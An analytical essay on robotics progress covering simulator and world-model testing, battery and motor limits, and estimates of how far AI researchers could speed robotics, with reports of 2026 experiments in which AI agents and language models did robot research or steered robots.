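Some paid work needs no reset because the next item arrives on its own. Rivière and Denain report that DYNA Robotics' machine folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4%. That implies about five failures, so the true rate could plausibly be between 98.6% and 99.8%. A full day of uninterrupted work was therefore too short to measure reliability as precisely as a factory needs. Reliability could be measured very precisely from the company's much longer commercial run, but only for towels.

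### Simulators as test beds

Simulated trials are cheap, and a program can reset and score them. But errors in how the simulator models contact can change the outcome, as can less obvious differences between the simulated and physical tests. Barreiros and colleagues compared simulated and physical success rates on two tasks.

| Task and policy | Simulation | Physical robot | Physical robot, with the simulation's time limit |
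|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwi, single-task | 13.5% | 44% | 20% |
| Kiwi, pretrained only | 2% | 20% | 4% |
| Kiwi, fine-tuned | 9% | 82% | 70% |
| Mug, single-task | 37.5% | 84% | 46% |
| Mug, pretrained only | 48.5% | 56% | 28% |
| Mug, fine-tuned | 46.5% | 88% | 50% |

The pretrained model scored highest with the mug in simulation and lowest in reality. The time limit explains most of the gap for the mug, but not for the kiwi. Nothing in the simulated trials suggested that the fine-tuned policy would be by far the best at moving a physical kiwi.

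This is a harsh test of simulation, because the researchers did not try to match the simulated and physical settings exactly, and they trained the single-task and fine-tuned policies separately for each. Still, a laboratory that chose a policy from the simulated scores alone would have chosen badly on both tasks.

### World models as test beds

Researchers can also test a policy inside a world model, which generates video for the policy to react to. Another AI system usually judges the result. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that such a test ranked eight policies almost exactly as RoboArena's physical trials had, with a correlation of 0.989, where 1 is a perfect match. The test took 100 hours on a graphics processor, but a laboratory could finish it in an afternoon by splitting the work across many processors.

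*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.983, for six policies. However, its world model generated video from movements each policy had already made, so the policies could not react to what the video showed. The study is therefore a weaker test of whether a world model can replace physical trials.

Not all world models are this accurate. *BWM* (2026) compared six of them with a conventional simulator and found correlations from 0.483 to 0.986. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models reversed the real ranking of two policies when they generated video in fewer steps to save computing time. *WorldFailBench* (2026) found that the best world model for judging a humanoid's failures at sweeping up trash was not always the best for collecting clothes. A laboratory therefore can't assume a world model that works for one task will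 work for another.

The mistakes can also favor or penalize particular policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that ordinary world models sometimes showed a robot completing a task after it had failed to grasp the object. In *PrimeSim* (2026), an ordinary world model underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, which is a serious flaw when the goal is to find the best one. *PrimeSim*'s own model ranked all eight policies correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points and a maximum of 7. Both papers measured accuracy against a conventional simulator, so neither shows how well the models would predict physical trials.

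A high correlation is also easier to achieve when the policies' success rates differ greatly. The eight policies in *PrimeSim* had success rates from 29% to 85%. An error of up to 7 points matters little across that range, but it could hide the difference between 90% and 95%. World models are therefore useful for discarding poor policies without testing them on a robot, but choosing between good ones still requires robot tests.

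### What extra robots could speed up

Most trials are independent, so a laboratory can run them in parallel. Twenty robots would cut the 43-hour comparison to a little over two hours, and a hundred could complete 3,000 three-minute trials in an hour and a half. Without automatic resets, though, a hundred robots would also need a hundred testers. The robots would also differ from one another, as the Toyota Research Institute's stations do in their camera positions, so a fair comparison has to run both policies on every robot.

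Using more robots does not shorten a single attempt. If a robot takes an hour to clean a kitchen, the first result takes an hour, and ten experiments that each build on the last take at least ten hours, plus training time. Researchers also cannot use more robots to find out quickly whether a robot hand will still work after two years of ordinary use.

Testing many robots at once only partly solves the problem of measuring rare failures. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which a hundred robots could complete in 15 hours. But the results apply only to the version of the policy that the researchers tested, and an update could introduce new failures. The trials also cover only the situations that the testers set up, which are unlikely to include a toddler pulling at the tablecloth.

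For short tasks on a table, extra robots with automatic resets could probably remove well over 90% of the delay. They would help much less with proving that a household robot is reliable, because that requires testing long tasks in many different homes and repeating some of the tests whenever the policy changes.

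## Batteries and motors: how long and how strongly robots can work

Long tests in people's homes are harder to run when the robot has to stop every few hours to recharge. In July 2026 critics complained that UBTECH's new U1 humanoid ran for only two to four hours. The company replied that this was typical of full-size humanoids, according to TechNode's *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four* (2026). A factory worker's shift lasts eight hours. However, a short running time may only make a robot more expensive to use, rather than unable to do the job.

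### How much an eight-hour battery weighs

A robot's running time is

t = E / P

where E is the energy in its battery and P is the average power it draws. Suppose a full-size humanoid draws 500 watts. An eight-hour shift then takes 4,000 watt-hours, or 4 kilowatt-hours. Good lithium-ion cells store about 250 watt-hours per kilogram, so the robot needs 16 kilograms of cells, plus their casing and wiring.

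The robot also has to carry that weight. If a 50-kilogram robot draws 500 watts without its battery, and its power use rises in proportion to its weight, 16 kilograms of cells would raise the draw to 660 watts and last only about six hours. The full eight hours would take 23.5 kilograms. The cells must also fit inside the torso and supply sudden bursts of power to dozens of motors, which is why humanoid makers tend to choose small cylindrical ones (Hawkins, 2026, in *Humanoid Robot Batteries*).

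The assumed 500 watts is realistic. New Equipment Digest's *Digit* lists an older, 45-kilogram version of Agility Robotics' humanoid with a 1,000 watt-hour battery that lasted three hours in light use and an hour and a half in heavy use. Those times imply average power draws of about 330 and 670 watts. Smaller robots use less. *Stay Seated* (2026) reports that a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, drew 111 watts while standing still. At that rate, its 421 watt-hour battery would last 3.8 hours. The measurement lasted only a minute, though, and walking or lifting would drain the battery faster.

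| Robot | Running time | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1, standing still | 3.8 hours | Calculated from measured power |
| Older Digit | 1.5 to 3 hours | Published specification |
| Typical full-size humanoid | 2 to 4 hours | UBTECH's statement |
| Best four-legged robots | 2 hours | Rivière and Denain's survey |
| Galbot S1 | Up to 8 hours | Press report |
| UBTECH Walker S3 | Up to 8 hours | Company claim |
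| Wheeled robots | 10 to 20 hours | Rivière and Denain's survey |

The eight-hour battery life reported for the Walker S3, a humanoid that UBTECH unveiled in November 2026, needs some caution because reports differ on how the robot achieves it. TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026) says it runs that long on one charge, but *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the eight-hour shift to a pair of batteries that can be exchanged in 30 seconds. The robot weighs 59.3 kilograms. If battery cells made up a tenth of that weight, they would hold about 1.5 kilowatt-hours, enough for an average of only 185 watts over eight hours without a swap. The older Digit robot used nearly twice that power in light work.

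### Why standing still uses so much power

Standing still takes almost no mechanical work, because nothing moves. *X2-N* (2026) simulated a robot with both legs and wheels, which needed an average of 0.12 watts of mechanical power to stand. Most of the G1's 111 watts therefore probably became heat in its motors, computer and other electronics. Letting the G1 sit on a chair reduced its power draw by 9%.

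Better bodies could save much of this energy. *Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024) describes Ranger, a walking robot that covered 65 kilometers in 31 hours on one charge. For its weight, it used half as much energy per kilometer as a person walking. But its developers designed it for a smooth track, and a small rock could trip it.

Waiting for better cells would be slower. The first commercial lithium-ion cells, which Sony sold in 1991, stored about 80 watt-hours per kilogram. That figure grew by an average of about 3.3% a year to reach 250 in 2026. At that rate, the next doubling would take 21 years. Solid-state cells might speed this up, but they are still some way from mass production. Halving a robot's power use would extend its running time as much as doubling the energy in its cells.

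### Swapping, fast charging, wheels and cables

A robot doesn't need to carry enough energy for a whole shift if it can get more during the shift. If each battery lasts two hours, a 30-second swap takes up only 0.4% of the robot's working time. Galbot's S1 can change its own battery, according to *Galbot’s S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours* (Gonzales, 2026). The owner has to buy spare batteries and a charger, but four kilowatt-hours of electricity cost an American business well under a dollar.

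Agility Robotics plans to use fast charging instead. Its next humanoid, Digit 5, should run for 90 minutes after nine minutes of charging, with early trials due in the first half of 2027 (IT之家's *充电9分钟工作90分钟，人形机器人要忙起来了* (2026)). That ratio would allow almost 22 working hours a day. Digit 4 works for only two minutes per minute of charging, which still allows 16 hours a day. A customer would therefore need about four of the older robots to match the hours of three new ones, so the better battery saves money but doesn't let the robot do a new kind of job.

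Fast charging has drawbacks. At 500 watts, 90 minutes of work uses 750 watt-hours, and replacing that in nine minutes takes 5 kilowatts, nearly three times what an ordinary American wall socket can supply. The robot would charge about 14 times a day. UBTECH's batteries are rated for 3,000 charge cycles, which would last about seven months at that pace. Agility and its supplier, Nyobolt, promise a long battery life but have not published a figure.

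A wheeled base can carry a heavier battery close to the floor, and it doesn't need motors to keep it upright. An arm that never leaves its workstation can run from the mains instead of a battery. These options cover most of the work in warehouses and factories, although wheels can't climb stairs and a cable gets in the way of a robot that moves.

### How heat limits a motor's strength

Electric motors have a different limit. A motor's torque, or turning force, is roughly proportional to the current in its windings, but the heat is proportional to the square of the current:

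torque = kI and heat = I²R

where I is the current, R is the resistance of the windings and k depends on the motor's design. Doubling the torque therefore produces four times as much heat. If the motor gets too hot, the insulation on its wires breaks down.

A motor takes time to heat up, so it can briefly produce much more torque than it can sustain. One that can sustain 20 newton-meters might reach 60 for a few seconds, while producing nine times as much heat. Athletic demonstrations are therefore weak evidence of endurance. Read's *Robot Locomotion Programme Thesis* points out that a robot capable of a backflip might still overheat if it carried loads for a whole shift.

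Holding something still also heats the motor. A 10-kilogram box at the end of a 60-centimeter arm puts about 59 newton-meters of torque on the shoulder, and the motor has to counter it for as long as the robot holds the box, unless a brake or spring takes the load.

Better cooling lets motors sustain more torque, but with diminishing returns, because doubling the torque quadruples the heat that must be removed. Honor, a smartphone maker, fitted liquid cooling to Lightning, the humanoid that won Beijing's robot half-marathon in April 2026. Its time of 50 minutes 26 seconds beat the human record of 57 minutes 20 seconds. Yicai Global's *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids* (2026) reports that the robot's joint motors can reach 400 newton-meters and that a pump moves more than four liters of coolant a minute. If the coolant behaves like water and warms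 by 10 degrees Celsius, it can carry away about 2.8 kilowatts of heat. An Honor engineer told PBS (2026) that the cooling system might also suit industrial robots.

### What gears gain and lose

Motors work most efficiently when they spin fast with little torque, but robots usually need slow, strong movements. Gears convert one into the other but, as in robot fingers, also make the joint harder to push. With a gear ratio of N, the motor turns N times for each turn of the joint, and, ignoring friction,

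joint torque = N × motor torque

felt inertia = N² × motor inertia.

Felt inertia, the motor's resistance to a push on the joint, grows with the square of the gear ratio N. The push has to make the motor spin N times as fast as the joint, and the gears then multiply the motor's resistance by N.

The invented designs below produce the same torque at the joint.

| | Small motor, 100:1 gears | Wide motor, 6:1 gears |
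|---|---|---|
| Motor torque | 0.6 newton-meters | 10 newton-meters |
| Joint torque | 60 newton-meters | 60 newton-meters |
| Motor inertia | 0.00002 kg·m² | 0.0005 kg·m² |
| Felt inertia | 0.2 kg·m² | 0.018 kg·m² |
| Equivalent weight at the end of a 30 cm limb | 2.2 kg | 0.2 kg |

The wide motor has 25 times the inertia of the small one, but its joint is 11 times easier to push. If the limb hits a person or a table, much less moving mass contributes to the impact.

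The design in the right-hand column resembles the *quasi-direct-drive* actuators that Sangbae Kim's group developed for MIT's Cheetah robots, with gear ratios of around six to one. "Direct drive" means no gears. The motors are wide and flat, so their magnets push far from the axis, which gives the motors more torque for their weight. Because the motor current indicates the contact force, the robot doesn't need separate force sensors, which saves money. Quanta Magazine reports that Kim's actuators have become cheaper and more widely available over the past decade.

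Low gearing makes it harder to hold a heavy load. If the gear ratio were cut from 100 to 6, the same motor would need 17 times the torque to hold the same weight, and would produce about 280 times the heat. A larger motor reduces the heat but adds weight to the limb. High gearing also wastes energy through friction. *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1* (Deniz, Vega and Parsons, 2026) measured the power used by one of the G1 robot's arms. The main loss was friction in five of the arm's seven joints and heating of the motor windings in the other two.

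Another compromise puts a spring between a highly geared motor and the limb. The spring softens contact, and the robot can work out the force from how far the spring bends, but the joint can't change its force as quickly. Agility Robotics points out that ants can lift many times their own weight, while elephants can't jump. Bigger machines are also weaker in proportion to their weight, so the company expects that large robots will always need gears.

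### Animals and robots, part by part

In a *Science Robotics* review, Burden and colleagues asked whether animals run better than robots because they have better parts. They compared five systems: power, frame, actuators, sensors and control. Some of their results for larger animals and robots follow.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Energy per kilogram of fuel or battery | Fat supplies about 50 times as much as batteries |
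| Peak torque per kilogram of actuator | Muscle produces 2 to 5 times as much as motors without gears; high gearing and springs can close the gap |
| Power per kilogram of actuator | Motors peak at 10 or more times the power of muscle |
| Efficiency of actuators | Motors can exceed 90%; most muscle is near 30% |
| Strength of the frame for its weight | Carbon fiber is about 10 times as strong as bone |
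| Sensors for touch and stretch | People have about 250,000; robots have far fewer |
| Signal delay | At least 1,000 times as long in nerves as in an Ethernet cable |

Fat is animals' clearest advantage over robots, although muscle wastes more energy than motors do. If muscle is 30% efficient and motors are 90% efficient, fat still delivers about 17 times as much mechanical work per kilogram as a battery. Motors have much higher peak power than muscle, but they too heat up under sustained effort, so their lead is smaller on long jobs.

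Burden and colleagues concluded that the parts explain only a little of the gap between how well robots and animals run. They imagined a cyborg fueled by fat, with muscles, carbon-fiber bones, fast wiring and a huge artificial brain. They suspected that roboticists still couldn't make it run as well as an animal, even in a simulation where the frame never broke and the motors were perfect. They therefore attributed most of the gap to how engineers combine the parts. Improving one part can make another worse, the combined system can behave unexpectedly, and there are too many possible designs to try them all. Engineers also lack good measures of agility and robustness, which makes it hard to tell whether a design has improved.

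The argument works by elimination, and nobody ran the cyborg experiment, so the conclusion depends partly on the researchers' intuition. Later evidence mostly supports it. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) notes that modern actuators already exceed muscle in power density and peak torque, but that four-legged robots have not gained a matching lead in speed.

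Lightning's victory is also easier to explain by better engineering than by a new kind of part. The previous year's winning robot, from a different developer, took 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Honor formed its team only a year before the race and ran 40,000 tests. The review's claim that animals are faster than robots at every size now needs qualifying, at least for people running long distances on a road. But a road race gives little evidence of how well robots handle mud, rubble or a load, where the review found the biggest gaps.

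If the review is right, better motors alone wouldn't help legged robots much, and designing the body and its control policy together would help more. The shortfall would then be partly a hardware problem and partly an algorithm problem.

### The British case for new actuators

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding two robotics programs because it expects the parts to matter too. Its robot dexterity program has £94 million and 26 funded teams (ARIA's *Robot Dexterity*). A second, £60 million program seeks order-of-magnitude improvements in how robots move (ARIA's *Robot Locomotion*).

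Jenny Read, who directs both, says that today's robots have stiff actuators that use a lot of power, and that they spend too much energy holding themselves up (Read (2026), in *Robot Locomotion*). Animals, by contrast, store energy in their tendons and release it with the next step. She argues that better software can't make up for a poor body in many outdoor settings, and she doesn't want the new program to assume conventional electric motors.

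Several of the actuators that ARIA funds need no gearbox. *Robot Actuators* (Gudipat and Read, 2025) describes soft pouches that change shape as electric charge pumps fluid inside them, and stretchy fibers that lengthen under voltage and shrink without it. Another company, Sangtera, uses surface tension and claims its actuators have hundreds of times the torque density of traditional ones. If such a device worked reliably at full size, it would largely remove the trade-off between strength and gentle contact.

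It is still very uncertain whether artificial muscles will become practical for robots. Researchers at Northwestern Engineering (2025) have built a human-sized leg with three soft artificial muscles, but a laboratory leg is far from a robot that works every day. Agility Robotics considers polymer muscles "still far away". The review also found that geared motors can match muscle, which supports the view of Quanta Magazine's interviewees that artificial muscles are unnecessary.

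*Robot Dexterity* (Read, 2024) argues that an operator's success doesn't prove that a robot's body is suitable, because the human brain is good at working around bad hardware. This answers Tedrake's argument that robots are already capable when people control them. A better body might do the same job with a much simpler policy. Read also doubted that robots could keep relying on cheaper computing, but that worry looks less pressing now. UBTECH says the Walker S3 has five to six times the computing power of its predecessor.

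The two sides are closer than their views on artificial muscles suggest. Read agrees with Burden and colleagues that engineers must design the robot as a whole, and her locomotion plan would drop component teams after a year unless a team building a complete robot needed their work. She also asks for evidence of which jobs robots can't do because of poor bodies, and accepts that regulation, perception or insurance might be the obstacle instead. ARIA has made a good case for trying new actuators, but it hasn't shown that most useful work requires them.

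### Jobs that batteries and motors rule out

Neither battery life nor motor strength explains why robots can't clean a kitchen. The objects are light, a socket is nearby, and a robot can recharge between chores. Xiaomi's humanoids have also completed a full eight-hour factory shift, sorting parts at the company's car plant, according to *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026).

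Long journeys far from a charger are much harder. Read's example is the Yorkshire Three Peaks, a 24-mile walk over rough ground that thousands of people complete each year. A humanoid walking at one meter per second and using 500 watts would need almost 11 hours and 5.4 kilowatt-hours, or about 21 kilograms of cells. The climbs, the battery's own weight and any load would add to that. Today's humanoids can't complete the walk unless somebody leaves batteries along the route. The same problem affects work on remote farms, in forests and at disaster sites. A combustion engine would provide far more energy for its weight, but it is noisy and produces fumes.

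Heavy lifting is difficult when the robot must also be light and gentle. Suppose a 60-kilogram humanoid lifts a 70-kilogram patient and holds the patient's center of mass 40 centimeters in front of its own. Each shoulder has to supply about 137 newton-meters, and Lightning's motors could exceed that, at least briefly. But the combined center of mass would be about 22 centimeters in front of the robot's own, probably past its toes, so the robot would fall forward unless it leaned back or held the patient closer. A heavy wheeled base would prevent the fall, but it couldn't carry the patient upstairs.

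## How much superhuman AI researchers would speed robotics up

Automated AI researchers might help design better batteries and motors as well as better control policies, though better software alone can't increase the energy a battery stores. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI would "solve robotics" soon after automating AI research. He thought automated researchers could probably do this because he considered robotics mainly a machine-learning problem rather than a hardware problem.

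*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a similar sequence. AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent around the end of the year. They then design new robots and help people convert existing factories to mass-produce them.

Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) expects robots to lag further behind software. Robots could build factories that build more and better robots, but Forethought thinks this feedback loop will start later than the one in which AI improves AI, and run more slowly at first. It estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI model at once, but would need years to manufacture millions of humanoids, even perfect ones. In the meantime, Forethought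 expects AI to direct human workers, which it guesses could raise physical output about tenfold.

### What the critics think is missing

Inference Magazine objects that most accounts of an intelligence explosion predict rapid progress in robotics without specifying what problems researchers would have to solve. It also doubts that robotics would advance as fast as AI research. An automated researcher can test an improved AI researcher entirely on a computer, but testing a robot algorithm requires slow, expensive feedback from the physical world.

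The same problem affects hardware. AI could suggest where to put the sensors in a robot's skin, given the wiring, flexibility and cost. But Inference Magazine argues that a simulation would be an imperfect substitute for seeing whether the material survives a month of intense use. Very good AI would reduce the number of prototypes needed, but not to zero. In a comment on the article, the blogger Dynomight argued that people would at first have to build the factories and do the physical research. He expected the loop between research, robots and factories to speed up gradually, after a substantial delay.

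Newman published his list of obstacles in September 2026, partly in response to a widespread belief in San Francisco that robots will soon do all physical labor. Besides hands, the list includes understanding cluttered scenes, replanning when a bolt is stuck, and knowing whether a nursing home resident's uneven step is normal or a sign that they are about to fall.

Better AI would help with some of the problems on Newman's list more than others. Planning a repair and interpreting an uneven step depend largely on knowledge and reasoning, and general-purpose models are already fairly good at both. Making touch sensors that survive heavy use depends more on materials and long tests. The list is good evidence that robotics requires a lot of work, but it doesn't show how quickly superhuman researchers could do it.

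### A simple formula for the speed-up

Robotics research consists partly of thinking and coding, which automated researchers could do much faster. The rest is physical work, such as recording demonstrations, running trials and building prototypes. Let s be the share of the total time that goes into thinking and coding, and k the number of times faster that AI does it. If the physical work takes as long as before, and the two kinds of work don't overlap, then

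overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall speed-up. Suppose AI thinks and codes 100 times faster than people, but physical work takes as long as before. If thinking and coding make up 80% of a ten-year project, those eight years shrink to about a month, but two years of physical work remain, so the project finishes about 4.8 times faster. If thinking and coding make up only 20%, the physical work still takes eight years, and the project finishes about 1.25 times faster.

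Making AI even faster would hardly change these results, since even infinitely fast thinking would give speed-ups of only 5 and 1.25. On this view, Inference Magazine is right that physical work would soon become the limit.

### Why better researchers might need fewer experiments

The main reply is that the formula treats superhuman researchers as fast but no wiser than people. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments, discard bad ideas in simulation, and invent algorithms that learn from fewer examples. If they cut the physical work by a factor of m, the formula becomes

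overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s)/m + s/k).

When thinking and coding make up 20% of the work, a tenfold cut in physical work raises the speed-up from 1.25 to about 12, so the ten-year project takes about ten months. AI that thinks 1,000 times faster instead of 100 makes almost no difference here, so the disagreement is almost entirely about how much physical work can be cut (m).

Money could also shorten the physical work. A million people recording their movements for 40 hours a week would produce 1.2 billion hours in 30 weeks, enough to close Goldberg's data gap if recordings of people count toward it. An AI company with enormous profits might be able to pay for this.

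But some tests take a fixed amount of time. Suppose thinking and coding again make up 20% of the work, and another 10% is durability tests that can't be shortened. If the remaining 70% shrinks tenfold, the speed-up is 5.8, less than half of what it would be without the durability tests. Engineers can partly reduce this delay by wearing parts out faster than normal use would, but they may miss failures that develop slowly.

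The table shows roughly what each diagnosis implies if AI thinks and codes 100 times faster. The values are illustrative, because nobody has measured s or m for robotics as a whole.

| What limits robots | Share of thinking and coding (s) | Cut in physical work (m) | Speed-up | Time for a ten-year project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 80% | 10 times | 36 | 3 months |
| Data, but AI finds ways to learn from much less | 20% | 10 times | 12 | 10 months |
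| Data, and robots still need as much | 20% | None | 1.25 | 8 years |
| Hardware, with half as much prototyping and testing | 40% | 2 times | 3.3 | 3 years |

Even if algorithms are the main limit on robotics, superhuman AI researchers might speed it up only modestly, because most of the time may go to testing on robots rather than to thinking and coding. Inventing an algorithm may take an afternoon, while comparing it properly with the old one can take 43 hours of robot time.

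### From writing rewards to programming a robot dog

AI systems have done parts of robotics research for several years, at first almost entirely in simulation. In Eureka, a language model wrote the *reward function*, the formula that scores a policy's attempts in reinforcement learning. The system trained a policy in a simulator with that formula, and the language model used the training statistics to revise the formula. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) explains that this worked because the simulator could run thousands of attempts a minute. A successor, DrEureka, also chose the settings for domain randomization, but it finished all its revisions before the policy ran on a physical robot, so none of them used results from physical trials.

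More recent AI agents can do more of the work. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes an agent that ran a project on four-legged walking, again in simulation. The agent edited the training code, ran experiments on four graphics processors, and spent much of its effort on engineering problems as well as research.

In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, split into two teams and tried to program a physical robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Claude took about half as long as the team without it. In a sequel with the same title, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) let a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, work almost alone. A researcher only connected the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved Claude's commands.

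On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds. The human team with Claude had taken about three hours, and the team without Claude about six. But most of this work was connecting to sensors and writing software, which needed few physical trials. When Opus 4.7 had to nudge the ball back to the starting point, it got the dog behind it but controlled the push badly and failed. This fits the formula well, since AI greatly sped up the coding but still struggled when it had to react to a rolling ball. The speed-up would probably have been smaller against experts. Ilie and colleagues report that a researcher with more robotics experience did get the dog to fetch on its own.

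### AI agents with their own robots

In the *ENPIRE* experiments, AI agents did research on up to eight physical two-armed robots. People first gave the agents a few minutes of successful and failed examples, and helped them build programs that reset the scene and judged each attempt. The agents then worked without help, reading papers, changing the training code, testing the results on their robots and copying one another's best ideas.

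The agents reached 99% success at pushing a T-shaped block into position, putting pins into holes and cutting a zip tie. However, Xiao and colleagues allowed the robot eight retries per run, so its success rate on the first try may have been lower. Physical trials were also essential. Agents based on three different AI models all solved the block task in simulation, but two of the three failed it on a physical robot.

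Increasing the number of robots and agents from one to eight cut the time for the block task from about five hours to two. This 2.5-fold speed-up is about what one would expect if 30% of the work couldn't be divided up. The pin task went from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The robots were idle part of the time while agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model to respond. In larger teams, agents spent more time reading one another's work. Even with physical experiments, then, thinking took a substantial share of the time, and faster AI would have shortened that time.

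*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents really learn. The researchers gave three models up to 12 hours of practice on a physical two-armed robot for each of five tasks, including stacking blocks and turning a cup upright. Each agent wrote a control program, which the researchers froze and ran on ten scenes set up by a person. Average scores, including partial credit, were 70% for Claude Fable 5.1, 41% for GPT-6 Astra and 36% for Claude Opus 5.

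Practice results overstated how well the programs worked. Six practice runs ended with ten successes in a row, but only one of those six programs then succeeded on all ten test scenes. The agents had been resetting the practice scenes themselves and rarely created difficult starting positions, so a person had to supply the harder test.

The failures are also some evidence that better researchers could do more with the same robot. None of the test scenes was physically impossible. In 87 of 116 failed or partly successful attempts, the program stopped because of a limit, rule or motion that the agent itself had chosen. For example, Fable 5.1 had decided that the arm could reach only 49 centimeters, but the arm could have reached 56 with the gripper tilted. A more careful researcher might have noticed this without any extra practice.

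Poor judgment can waste experiments too. In one simulated run, Claude Opus 5 wrote a program to check whether the robot had placed an object correctly. The program reported success 699 times and was wrong 91% of the time. The agent saved these results as facts, and later sessions relied on them. Without independent checks, automated researchers could make many such mistakes quickly.

Wang and colleagues also had an agent generate simulated demonstrations and train a VLA on them. In the hardest set of tasks, the VLA scored 21% on those with fewer than 50 successful demonstrations and 94% on those with at least 300. Easier tasks probably produced more successful demonstrations, so the gap overstates the effect of data. Still, the agent's research depended on how quickly the simulator could supply examples.

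Physical practice can be quick when a task is short and easy to score. In another of their experiments, a Fable 5.1 agent taught a SharpaWave hand to type digits at more than five keys a second within two and a half hours. The agent practiced only on the physical hand, and an accurate simulation of it later proved hard to build. A longer task such as cleaning a kitchen doesn't give such fast feedback.

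### Language models that steer robots

If AI could operate robots as well as people can, as Byrnes expects, automated researchers would have much less robotics research left to do. In July 2026 this still looked distant. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found that the best language model tested completed 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks when it moved the arm itself. Controlling a legged robot's joints in real time would have required about 83 decisions a second, but the models made fewer than one every two seconds. Letting them reason for longer mostly didn't help.

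OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that the model could specify exact positions for a gripper instead of only giving instructions to another policy. On RoboDojo, a set of simulated tests, it outperformed all 40 specialized robot policies on the public leaderboard. But *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) puts its success rate at only 22% overall and 4% on precision tasks.

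Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did much better on a different test in November. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had each language model steer a simulated Unitree G1 through ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model got five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts.

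GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part to a cart on a conveyor. The models did much worse at household tasks. In 90 attempts across all models, they put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack and no laundry in the washing machine. Artificial Analysis ran the tests only in simulation, so errors in simulating contact between objects could have made the tasks easier or harder than they really are.

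GPT-6.2 Astra also outperformed GPT-6 Astra on physical robots. The robotics company XDOF tested it on 16 two-armed tasks, with 30 trials of each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives an average success rate of 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The new model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt. No AI had done either in XDOF's tests, despite 143 earlier attempts at the T-shirt. XDOF can run all 480 trials in a day on six robots, so physical testing needn't delay comparisons between models on short tasks like these.

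### Slow, expensive and possibly useful as teachers

Language models succeed more often when they can look again after every movement. In the *SEAR* experiments, GPT-6 Astra scored 88% when it controlled the robot live, more than double its frozen program's score. But a typical live attempt took 12.8 minutes of robot time, compared with 3.8 for a frozen program.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. The model achieved unprecedented results on 12 benchmarks when it could see example demonstrations and take many more steps than usual. On eight physical robot set-ups, the demonstrations were expensive to collect, and the model couldn't always use extra time to succeed more often.

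Running the model also takes a lot of compute. In the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), 50 simulated attempts at direct control used 1.13 billion tokens, or about 23 million each. Pairing the model with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 policy cut token use by 45%. That suggests a division of labor in which the large model decides what to do and corrects mistakes while a smaller policy makes most of the movements.

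Roboticists disagree about how long this division will last. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could plausibly do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton thought Astra was too slow to react to sudden changes. It is also too big to run on a robot, so the robot would need a smaller policy whenever its internet connection failed.

Slow models could still speed up research by producing data. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to create simulated environments and training examples. Researchers could also train a small, fast policy on recordings of the successful attempts of a model that takes ten minutes to put away a cup. This would replace some human operators, but collecting the recordings would still require robots.

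The main difficulty is that a policy trained on a teacher's demonstrations rarely surpasses the teacher. When Wang and colleagues' agent trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) on demonstrations from its own control programs, the VLA did better than the programs on 15 of 305 simulated tasks, equally well on 164 and worse on 126. A language model that can't load laundry therefore can't produce good demonstrations of it, at least until it succeeds occasionally and reinforcement learning can build on those successes.

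### Forecasts for robots alone

The most recent forecast is from Playground, a company that evaluates robot policies. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks policies by their odds of outscoring π0, an early Physical Intelligence model, on the same benchmark. The best policy's odds doubled about every five months for two years, but since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks.

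The best language model currently finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks in one test with physical robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing. If the pace since September continued for a year, the best model would finish about nine in ten, and each would take about three minutes and cost $12. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter.

The faster projection rests on less than three months of data. Most of the jump came from Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were released within eight days of each other. Policies designed specifically for robots are still improving at the slower pace. Assuming that the recent pace will last a year would be risky, but the slower projection looks too pessimistic if AI companies keep improving their general models' ability to control robots.

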